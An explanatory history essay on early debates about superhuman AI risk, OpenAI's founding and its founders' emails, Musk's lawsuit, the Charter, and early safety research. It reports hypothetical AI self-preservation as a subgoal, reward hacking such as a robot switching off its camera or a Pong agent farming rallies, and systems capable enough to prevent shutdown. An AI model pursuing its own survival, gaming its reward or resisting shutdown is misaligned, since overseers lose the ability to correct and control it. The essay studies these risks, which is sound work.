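In early 2015, Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and OpenAI did not yet exist. He wrote his two blog posts of that time as an investor who had once studied in Stanford's AI laboratory, though people often quote them as the words of an AI developer. In the first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

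Altman was ranking superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) among other dangers, some of which, such as an engineered virus, he thought were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He gave no figures, but suppose that such a virus has a 90 per cent chance of appearing and, if it appears, a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone, while SMI has a 10 per cent chance of being built and, if built, a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. The risk of extinction would be 0.09 per cent from the virus and 1 per cent from SMI. SMI would then be the greater threat to humanity's existence, even though it would be very unlikely to cause extinction.

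Altman then made Omohundro's point that a machine pursuing some other goal might wipe people out through indifference, by taking the resources they need. His own example was hand-washing, which people do because bacteria get in the way of their plans, not out of ill will. The argument had reached him at least partly through Bostrom, whose book he called the best thing he had seen on the topic.

Altman gave two reasons why an AI program might try to preserve itself. AI programs usually have what he called a fitness function, a quantity the program maximizes. He predicted that someone would probably try giving a program the function "survive and reproduce", which would be reckless. Even if nobody did, he argued, survival would be a useful subgoal for many other functions, and he had learned at Stanford that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. He supported the subgoal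 argument by pointing out that survival had worked well for biological life. The comparison is weak, because evolution selected living things for survival over billions of years, whereas a program that sorts photographs has no use for survival.

Altman's weakest argument concerned the absence of any sign of aliens. One of his favourite explanations was that every intelligent species builds machines that destroy it. But such machines ought to be at least as visible as their makers, so he had to suppose that they then hide "for some reason".

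He argued that it was hard to predict when SMI would arrive, mostly because nobody understood how human intelligence worked. Researchers might be completely off track or "one algorithm away". Human brains look much like chimpanzee brains but produce very different abilities, so a small change in design might matter a great deal. People also missed signs of progress because they kept redefining intelligence to exclude whatever machines had just learned to do, such as playing chess. He admitted that there had been little progress in 40 years on the parts that seemed really hard, such as learning and creativity, and he thought SMI was probably still some way off. But he said it was hard to hold strong opinions about whether it was ten years away or a hundred, and he called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to agree that SMI would be very dangerous and then dismiss it as remote.

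That limited conclusion is sound, because people can't safely plan on having a hundred years if nobody can rule out ten. Altman went further when he described progress as a "double exponential", in which computers and human-written programs improve exponentially and self-improving software adds a second exponential. The self-improvement had not begun. Khatchadourian wrote later that year that no programmer had created code that could substantially improve itself.

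In his second post, Altman called for regulation, first by the American government and then by all others. He proposed a new agency because he thought the government had lost the trust of the technology industry. The agency would watch for groups that were training an SMI or getting help from one. Companies working on SMI would periodically show it what their systems could do, without revealing how they worked. Past a certain point, developers might have to use computers cut off from all networks, have outsiders review parts of their code, and have a person approve each round of self-improvement. The agency would also fund groups that complied, especially for safety research.

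He answered the objection that nobody could enforce such rules by arguing that an SMI would probably come from a well-funded group rather than a lone inventor, and that most investors and large companies don't want to break major laws. To those who feared that another country would build one first, he replied that a little regulation would not cancel out the American lead.

But he doubted that his safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors, since "humans will always be the weak link". He also wanted the law to require that the first SMI do no harm to humanity, detect any other SMI without acting against it, and otherwise have no effect on the world. He admitted that nobody knew how to build a machine that followed such rules. Such a machine would earn its builder nothing and could only warn of the next SMI. His hope that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the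 good guys" depended on officials being able to tell them apart.

Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei, who had told Tallinn in 2011 that there might be no bomb to defuse. Amodei did not necessarily agree with the drafts. By August he was a scientific adviser to the Open Philanthropy Project. GiveWell judged, in a review that drew on his advice, that campaigning for regulation would be premature. Amodei told the reviewers that one of the most serious and least studied dangers might be a form of misuse, in which a country uses advanced AI to run its military.

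Altman's most repeated line comes from a 2015 conference held by the home-rental company Airbnb. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) quotes it from a Business Insider report. Speaking on stage about the growing market for AI, Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies". It sounds like a joke for an audience of technology workers. It is also a stronger claim than the one in his first post, where "probably" applied to how SMI ranked among threats, not to the end of the world. Still, he had written in the second post that a good outcome was "not the default case", and in the on-stage interview he also said that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, ten thousand times what Musk had given.

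### The researchers who disagreed

Khatchadourian observed that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI. Most of them objected to the timing. He quotes an unnamed leading researcher who said he didn't worry about dangerous AI for the same reason he didn't worry about "overpopulation on Mars". Other accounts credit the comparison to Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. It makes a fair point about priorities, because working on a problem that may never arise takes effort away from real ones. But Mars would fill up slowly and visibly, so settlers could deal with crowding when it came, whereas Bostrom's concern was that superintelligence might arrive without that kind of warning.

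Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, thought it was ridiculous to discuss the matter when AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex", although he had signed the open letter. He accepted that the field would one day have to face the question, but said nobody responsible would predict anything remotely like real AI within five to ten years, and asked to see evidence. There was little evidence beyond opinion. In a survey that Bostrom helped to run, the median researcher gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050, and many gave a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive within ten years. Khatchadourian called such surveys unscientific.

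Russell used a story from physics to answer the argument that advanced AI was too far off to worry about. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had done as much as anyone to explain the atom, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from it as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, irritated by the newspaper report the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a great expert can call something impossible shortly before someone works out how it might be done. It isn't evidence that AI was close to a similar breakthrough, and many earlier predictions about AI had failed because they were too bold.

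Selman's objection was more technical. The work needed to solve many computing problems grows exponentially with their size, so extra power achieves very little. A program that must find the best combination of *n* yes-or-no decisions may have to check 2^*n* possibilities, and a computer a thousand times faster can then handle only about ten more decisions, since 2^10 is 1,024. If designing a better mind is a problem of this kind, Good's explosion would stall. Nobody knew whether it was. Human engineers design things without checking every possibility, and a machine might do the same. But the history of chess gives Selman some support, because, as GiveWell pointed out, programs took decades to get from the level of strong players to beating every human.

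LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, argued that it was too early to research ways of controlling a superintelligent AI because nobody yet knew what form it would take. When IEEE Spectrum raised this argument in an interview about his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Tegmark replied that people should still think about what might go wrong, even if they didn't know exactly what it would be. They disagreed about how much useful work people could do in advance, as Karnofsky and Tallinn had in 2011. LeCun's argument was stronger for work on a machine nobody could describe, but the letter he signed in 2015 had also listed research on systems that already existed.

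Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, rejected the debate itself, saying that it was "really about religion" and that people were dramatising their beliefs with a story about the end of days. That may explain why some of them found the argument attractive, but it doesn't identify a flaw in the argument. Russell complained that many critics attacked the idea of a conscious machine that turned against people out of spite, when the actual worry was a machine that faithfully pursued a badly chosen goal.

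Hinton, who had spent decades developing deep learning and now worked part-time for Google, fitted neither side. Some months before his article came out in November 2015, Khatchadourian overheard Hinton talking to Bostrom after a meeting at the Royal Society in London. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070, which put him with the sceptics on timing. He also said he was "in the camp that is hopeless", and when Bostrom asked what he meant, he answered that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

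Hinton had so far been describing misuse. When Khatchadourian asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because biology has wired her to respond, but otherwise there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence". Another scientist called everyone away for drinks before Hinton could say more.

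## Why did people who feared AI set up OpenAI to build it?

Hinton admitted that he kept working on AI because he could not resist the prospect of discovery, even though he expected governments to abuse it. Altman's reason was more strategic. On 25 May 2015, a few months after his blog posts about superhuman machines, he told Musk in an email that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought it could attract many of the fifty or so best researchers and pay them like the staff of a successful start-up, while a nonprofit held the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

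The exchange opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a LessWrong compilation of messages that became public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. The founders wrote these messages before they had a legal case to argue, which makes them better evidence of their reasoning than anything they have said since. But some passages are blacked out, the founders also talked by phone, and they were often trying to persuade or recruit somebody.

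By 24 June Altman had planned a laboratory that would start with seven to ten people and aim to create the first general AI. The AI would be used for "individual empowerment", which he thought the safest version of the future, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". The researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so their wealth would not depend on what they built. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and five people would decide what that meant when it was unclear. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all". Neither man mentioned the tension between spreading power and leaving these decisions to five technology magnates.

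OpenAI opened on 11 December with a promised $1 billion. Musk had suggested the figure three weeks earlier, arguing that $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He had also offered to cover whatever other donors didn't. He gave $38 million before he left the board in 2018, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

None of the founders wrote out their whole argument in one place, but the emails and launch statements contain four premises:

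1. Someone will build AGI whatever the founders do.
2. It matters who builds it first.
3. Google must not be the only organisation able to build it.
4. Sharing the technology widely prevents a monopoly of power.

If all four hold, people who fear AGI have a reason to build it themselves and give it away. This reasoning also assumes that AGI is dangerous. Three days after the launch, a columnist for Fortune (2015) said he was not frightened at all, because history suggested that people eventually harness technology.

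### Would someone build it anyway?

When Altman told Musk that AI could "almost definitely not" be stopped, he gave no argument. Slowing AI down is easier than stopping it, and a ten-year delay would be very valuable if Bostrom was right that learning to control a superintelligence might take longer than building one.

Altman's own blog posts suggested that a delay was possible, because he expected a superhuman machine to come from a rich, law-abiding group, which a government can watch. In the May email he promised that the new project would "aggressively support all regulation", but in June he advised waiting until the laboratory was under way before releasing a letter on regulation that he and Musk had discussed. He would pair the letter with a message about the constraints the world needed, and he offered to leave Musk's name off it.

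The hiring plan also weakens the premise that somebody would build AGI anyway. Altman wanted to hire many of the roughly fifty people he thought could make the difference between winning and losing. If so few people matter that much, the date of AGI depends partly on where they work and how much computing power they have. The founders could therefore change when AGI was built, even if somebody would have built it eventually.

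### Why not leave it to Google?

Google was in some ways a surprising company for them to fear. It owned DeepMind, where Legg had warned about extinction years before Altman did. DeepMind's founders had also reportedly made an ethics board part of the sale. Altman did not explain in his 2015 emails what he expected Google to do wrong.

In public, the founders talked about incentives. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) argued that a research group with no need to make money could concentrate on doing good. It wanted a leading institution ready to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest when human-level AI came within reach. The announcement did not mention extinction, but it said it was hard to imagine how much such AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", which covers both loss of control and misuse.

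Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who was finishing a doctorate at Stanford, made the case more fully in an interview with Fan (2015), in *Inside OpenAI*. He saw little threat from AI in the next five or ten years and thought biology a far more pressing danger. But he said that if there was a 1 per cent chance of something "crazy and groundbreaking", a few companies having a monopoly on it started to sound scary. Other things being equal, he would rather it happened inside a nonprofit.

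In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that the laboratory needed to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, to 5,000 as soon as possible. After that, he said, its spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially, though he believed less than $10 billion would be enough to build AGI. By then the founders had begun to plan a for-profit company, which would have some of the incentives they distrusted in Google.

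Musk's reasons were more personal. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, in February 2016. He thought it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He did not say what Hassabis had done to earn that description. That April, a reporter asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called his fears hysterical. Musk said no one company or person should control AI, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

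By September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever also feared that Musk could gain control of an AGI. He wanted to run the planned company, and Brockman understood that he was insisting on 50 to 60 per cent of the shares. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew. On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told him that the structure offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They argued that since Musk feared Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, it would be a bad idea to build a company in which he could become a dictator himself. They also questioned why Altman wanted so much to be chief executive and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal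 battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* traces the later lawsuit to this quarrel.

The quarrel supports the premise that it matters who builds AGI first, at least if the winner can control it. It also suggests that founding a rival to Google was not enough, because the founders then had to decide which of them to trust. But as Brockman told Musk in January 2018, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." If nobody can control an AGI, who owns it matters only to the extent that some builders would be more careful than others.

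### Would sharing keep power spread out?

The blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes at length an interview that Musk and Altman gave the journalist Steven Levy around the time of the launch. Musk said that they thought many AIs were probably better than a few. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence in time, and said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would empower a Dr Evil. Musk said that they had debated the question quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would stop the occasional villain in the same way. He thought the real danger was a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr Evil got hold of it.

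Altman's comparison with human society works where defending is about as easy as attacking, as when a town full of honest people catches a burglar. It fails for an engineered virus, which Altman had put on his own list of dangers, because even a million honest biologists cannot recall one once someone has released it. Nobody knew which case AI would resemble. Brockman was more cautious than Altman when a fact-checker from the magazine Wired sent him questions in March 2016. He thought many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep a bad one in check, but would not claim to have all the answers.

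Sharing research does not give everyone the same capabilities, because running a powerful AI also takes computers. Sutskever told Musk in June 2017 that a university laboratory had once been able to compete with Google, because Google's extra machines only let it run more experiments at a time. Researchers had recently learned to combine hundreds of processors in one large experiment, so the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times bigger. Karpathy, by then working for Musk at Tesla, argued in January 2018 that Google could copy any published advance almost at once and run it on a scale OpenAI could not afford. He warned that by publishing, OpenAI might be "making things worse" and helping Google for free. Two years earlier, he had told Fan that opening up research was perhaps a good way to prevent a monopoly.

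OpenAI's promise to share also exists in two versions. The announcement on its website now says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Brockman and Sutskever, 2015), the Future of Life Institute's launch-day reprint, ends the same sentence with "as is possible safely". Alexander quoted the version without "safely" six days later. Either OpenAI dropped the qualification within a week, or the press release and the website differed from the start. The founders had certainly discussed a limit on sharing. In November, Altman had told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule.

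### Alexander's objection

Alexander's essay of 17 December 2015 opens with a fable. In the 1920s, rich and clever people worry that the first country to build an atomic bomb will rule the world. They discover a bomb that needs no uranium and can be made by anyone from the engine of a Model T Ford, but a small mistake in building it destroys a hemisphere. They send the instructions to every household to prevent a monopoly, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

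Alexander thought that Levy and the founders were worrying about the wrong villain. Dr Evil could use a superintelligence only if somebody had already solved the problem of controlling one, which would be better news than Alexander expected. He imagined a race between Dr Good, who tests her AI for as long as it takes, and Dr Amoral, who is faster because he skips the testing. Dr Good can win only if the best researchers join her and give her a long lead. If she publishes her work before the tests are finished, Dr Amoral downloads it and switches it on.

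Publishing the design lets more groups run it, so whether anyone runs it carelessly depends on the least careful group. Suppose that each group has a 1 per cent chance of running it carelessly, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 per cent with one group and 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, with a hundred.

Alexander's conclusion depends on his stated assumptions that powerful AI will be hard to control and that there will be a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump from modest to superhuman ability. Like Altman in his blog posts, he argued that only a small change separates a chimpanzee's intelligence from a human's. He agreed that OpenAI's approach made the most sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control.

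He was less convincing about concentrated power. He pointed out that Microsoft had once seemed about to take over the internet but then lost ground to Apple and Google, and that governments break up or regulate companies that grow too strong. But governments don't always act in time, and he had little to say about a government that used AI against its own people. These gaps don't undermine his main point that, if extinction is a serious possibility, a world run by Google is a smaller evil.

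The fable also assumes that the instructions for building an AGI are complete, but OpenAI had no AGI design to publish in 2015. And because it trailed Google, it had no lead to give away. Alexander's objection was therefore mostly about what OpenAI would do later, and he hoped it had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

### What OpenAI said in private

On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is blacked out sent Musk a link to the essay, warning that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded it to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Sutskever answered within the hour. He summarised, without disputing it, the objection that if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, openness helps "someone unscrupulous" with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that it would make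 sense to "start being less open" as OpenAI came closer to building AI. He added that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup".

Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Only weeks before, Altman had made Levy a much broader promise, that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. OpenAI did not keep the limits wholly secret, though the public did not hear that openness was partly a way to hire people. Karpathy had told Fan that the laboratory had no obligation to share everything, and that in this sense its name was a misnomer. Brockman's draft reply to Wired said that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

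Sutskever's answer requires a laboratory to notice that AGI is approaching so that it can become less open, but it would get the least warning in a hard takeoff. By the time it noticed, it would also have published years of work that others could build on.

Other writers soon began treating openness as several separate choices. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and noted that people working on AI safety disagreed with one another. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, compared different forms of openness.

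### Did a cautious newcomer speed up the race?

Alexander ended with a different worry. People in the field had given him the impression that competition was heating up, and that careless teams were moving too fast for any careful team to keep up and stay careful. OpenAI looked to him like "an act of desperation". Legg had decided to build AGI before somebody less careful could, and Altman and Musk were now using much the same reasoning against Legg's company.

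Even a small increase in haste can cancel the benefit of a more careful laboratory joining the race to build AGI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AGI built by Google has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, one built by OpenAI has a 10 per cent chance, and OpenAI has a one in four chance of finishing first. If OpenAI's entry changes nothing else, the overall risk falls from 20 per cent to 17.5 per cent. But if the competition makes both laboratories hurry and adds three percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk becomes 20.5 per cent, slightly higher than it would have been without OpenAI.

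OpenAI behaved like a competitor. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to his staff, and the next day OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000. Musk wanted "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. In July 2017 Sutskever listed "an overwhelming hardware advantage" among the things OpenAI needed. The laboratory had opened with no safety research under way. Karpathy told Fan that it was "not currently actively working on AI safety" and that most of the research it had in mind looked conventional.

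It is much harder to show that any of this brought AGI closer. Companies were already competing fiercely for researchers, and Brockman noted that Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founders about $1.25 million a year. Karpathy estimated that DeepMind spent around $250 million in 2016, not counting computing, while OpenAI had only 55 employees in mid-2017. In its first two years, OpenAI was probably too small to determine how fast Google moved.

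The founders' basic answer, which Altman gave in his first email, was that AI was coming anyway. Karpathy put it less confidently. When Fan asked whether OpenAI was comfortable as a gatekeeper for the field, Karpathy called its position a "lesser evil" argument and said, "I think it's still bad". In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should put more effort into safety and make it known that it was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". In the same email, he proposed a massive data centre, custom hardware and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020.

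### What the trial added

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and sued OpenAI in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity" by building a for-profit business on top of the nonprofit. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk and Altman both testified about events from more than ten years earlier, and both had much to gain. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, Musk wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal, and OpenAI was worth $852 billion.

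Musk told the court about an argument with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, who had called him a "speciesist" for putting human beings ahead of digital minds. Tegmark had described the same quarrel in his book *Life 3.0* in 2017, when Musk was still on OpenAI's board, so Musk did not invent the story for the trial. Tegmark was hardly neutral, however, since Musk had given his institute $10 million. None of the founders' published emails from 2015 mentions the quarrel. Altman proposed the laboratory, so the quarrel does not explain where the idea came from, though it may explain why Musk was willing to join.

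Altman and OpenAI said Musk was trying to damage a competitor. The emails support part of their case, since they show that Musk himself had sought control of a for-profit OpenAI, but they don't settle whether Altman kept his own promises.

Russell testified about the dangers of racing to build AGI, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited how much anyone could say about extinction. The jury had to decide questions about a charitable trust and timing, not whether AI might kill everyone or whether OpenAI had made that more likely.

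On 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Fortune, 2026). The law gave Musk three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022 respectively. Musk said he had not understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023. But in March 2019 Altman had sent him a draft of the announcement of OpenAI's for-profit arm, and when the news came out, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it.

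The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. They also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped it do so, or whether Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away OpenAI's staff, as OpenAI argued in its defence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk said he would appeal.

### The Charter

OpenAI gave its most considered answer to the objections about racing and openness in the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles. Altman sent Musk a draft on 2 April 2018, and OpenAI published the Charter a week later. The draft defined the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this. It would have to stay at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

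The draft warned that a race in the last stage of AGI development might leave no time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

This was an unusual commitment for a laboratory, and it partly answers the objection, because two careful groups would no longer have to race each other to the end. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough. Its founders had feared that DeepMind's chief might become a dictator, so they might well have judged that DeepMind did not qualify, and the race they had worried about in 2015 would have continued. The clause also did nothing to slow the years of competition before that last stage, and it did not require OpenAI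 to slow down if it was ahead.

The draft set out as OpenAI's public policy what Sutskever had told Musk privately about openness in 2016. OpenAI still published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The draft did not mention recruitment. Musk, who had left the board six weeks earlier, replied within an hour that it sounded fine.

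## What did the laboratories do about the risk between 2016 and 2018?

OpenAI opened in December 2015 with no safety research under way, and DeepMind's first safety hire had agreed to work on the subject only part-time. By April 2018, when OpenAI published its Charter, both laboratories had safety researchers, and some of them had run an experiment together. Their papers rarely mentioned human extinction. Most of the work concerned simulated robots and old video games, which the researchers could experiment on straight away and which their peers were more likely to take seriously.

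### What the wider field thought

In 2016 few machine-learning researchers dismissed the danger outright, but most saw little point in working on it yet. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21 per cent) replied. The survey, run in May and June 2016, asked what would happen in the long run if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Together, the respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of such machines within 45 years.

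The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance to an extremely good outcome and 5 per cent to one labelled "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)". Michael Littman had once put a comparable risk at "epsilon". The survey measured opinion, and Grace and colleagues noted that experts have a poor record of predicting political events. People with strong views may also have been more likely to reply, although the invitation did not mention the topic. Researchers who didn't reply had about 4,500 citations on average, compared with 2,700 for those who did.

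Other answers better explain the field's behaviour. Respondents read an extract from Stuart Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Seventy per cent thought the problem it described was at least moderately important, and only 11 per cent said the problem was not real. Yet 63 per cent thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and about 8 per cent thought it more valuable. Nearly half wanted society to give higher priority to research on reducing the risks of AI in general. Anyone who hoped to recruit these people needed to show them something useful to do about the danger, since most already accepted that it was conceivable.

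### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In June 2016, as the survey was closing, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed safety problems for researchers to work on. Of the six researchers who wrote it, three worked at Google Brain, a Google research group separate from DeepMind, one at OpenAI and two at universities. Legg and Sutskever gave them detailed comments. One of the six, Paul Christiano, had support from a Future of Life Institute grant, under the programme that Musk's $10 million had started.

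"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" dealt with accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real AI systems. It illustrated five kinds with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Where the design fails |
|--|--|--|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest route | The goal leaves out things people care about |
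| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess | The goal has a loophole |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone as if it were a sweet wrapper | Checking with people is too expensive to do often |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket | Learning by trial and error includes dangerous trials |
| Distributional shift | Use office methods on a factory floor | The robot trained in a different setting |

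The first problem is harder to fix than it looks. The robot's designers can subtract points for breaking the vase, but an office contains countless things like the vase, and nobody can list them all. They could instead subtract points for any change to the room, but then the robot has a reason to stop people from moving the furniture. Counting only the changes that would not have happened if the robot had stood still works better, but if the robot is carrying a heavy box, suddenly doing nothing may be the most harmful choice.

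Another idea was to penalise the robot for gaining influence over its surroundings. One measure of influence from information theory, called empowerment, depends on how many distinguishable results an agent can bring about. An agent that can only press a button or leave it alone has one bit of empowerment (log₂ 2 = 1), even if the button cuts off the electricity to a million homes. A penalty on empowerment could also backfire, since a robot could reduce its influence by smashing the vase now so that it can't smash it later.

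These examples are a household version of the argument in Altman's first blog post, where people die because a machine's goal takes no account of them. Amodei and colleagues cited Bostrom's book for the larger version, but wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that invoking them could lead to needless speculation. They left longer-term questions to the "futurist community", meaning groups such as Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, whose work they described as more philosophical. Amodei had made a similar complaint to Tallinn in 2011.

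The choice let researchers accept the whole paper without having any view on superintelligence. It also suggested experiments that someone could finish and publish, such as training a speech recogniser on clear recordings and checking whether it could detect its own failures on noisy ones. Yudkowsky had blamed the field's neglect on researchers' need for another publication within three months, and experiments like these would give them papers to publish.

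Other researchers took up the list. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, a 2019 paper on programs that improve by a process like natural selection, adopted its five problems as a framework. DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple simulated environments, included a test of whether a program could reach its destination without doing anything irreversible. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called the list a "landmark paper" in a field that it defined as focused on long-term risks from AGI, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the cleaning robot example. The framing only partly explains this influence, because AI systems were also becoming more capable and more widely used, which gave everyone more reason to care about their failures.

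A robot that hides rubbish is a nuisance, but its owner can switch it off. The argument about extinction depends on a system capable enough to prevent that, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentioned the problem of shutting a system down only in passing. Amodei and colleagues believed that experiments on current systems would help reduce both short-term and long-term risks. That is plausible for mistakes that occur at every level of ability, such as a badly chosen goal, but less so for safeguards that work only because the robot is too limited to get around them.

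### The first safety teams

Amodei and Christiano both moved to OpenAI within months. The conference programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists them at OpenAI in January 2017, along with Catherine Olsson, who also spoke at the workshop on AI safety research held before the conference. It lists Viktoriya Krakovna, who had helped to found the Future of Life Institute, at DeepMind, and Jan Leike at both DeepMind and Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The groups were small, and their members already knew one another and often had ties to the organisations that had been warning about AI for years.

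The researchers still talked about AGI. At the workshop, Amodei and Leike joined Yudkowsky on a panel about what could go wrong with it and how to prevent that. Amodei, Legg and Krakovna later sat on another about which technical research would do most to secure a good outcome. Writing about accidents was therefore a choice of method and audience, made while the researchers were still thinking about more powerful systems.

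### Nine hundred judgements and a backflip

In June 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an experiment on one of the hardest parts of getting a robot to do its job, which is telling it what people want. Legg and Amodei both worked on the paper. OpenAI's founders still saw DeepMind as the rival to beat at the time.

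In reinforcement learning, a programmer normally writes the formula for the reward. This is simple for a game with a score, but very hard for a task such as a backflip, since the formula would have to describe a good backflip in terms of joint angles and speeds. People who could never write that formula can still recognise a backflip when they see one. The method used this ability in a loop of three steps, all running at the same time:

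1. The program acts in a simulated world and tries to earn as much predicted reward as it can.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, adjusts itself to fit the person's choices and supplies the reward for the first step.

The predictor gives each moment of a clip a number. If the numbers for two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, it estimates the probability that a person will prefer the first as

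P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win. If R₁ is 3 and R₂ is 1, P is about 88 per cent. When the person prefers the second clip, training adjusts the predictor to shrink the gap. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the 88 per cent to about 84 and limits the effect of one careless click.

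They taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do repeated backflips and land upright each time. This took 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. For most of the standard tests, they hired contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and received only a one- or two-sentence description of each task. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks, even though the program never saw the true reward.

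On seven Atari video games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the results were more mixed. The program did better than ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game *Enduro*, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In *Qbert* it never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips confused the people judging them. When the researchers collected all the comparisons for *Pong* at the start instead of throughout training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. This was another case of reward hacking, because the program was maximising a faulty prediction of what people wanted.

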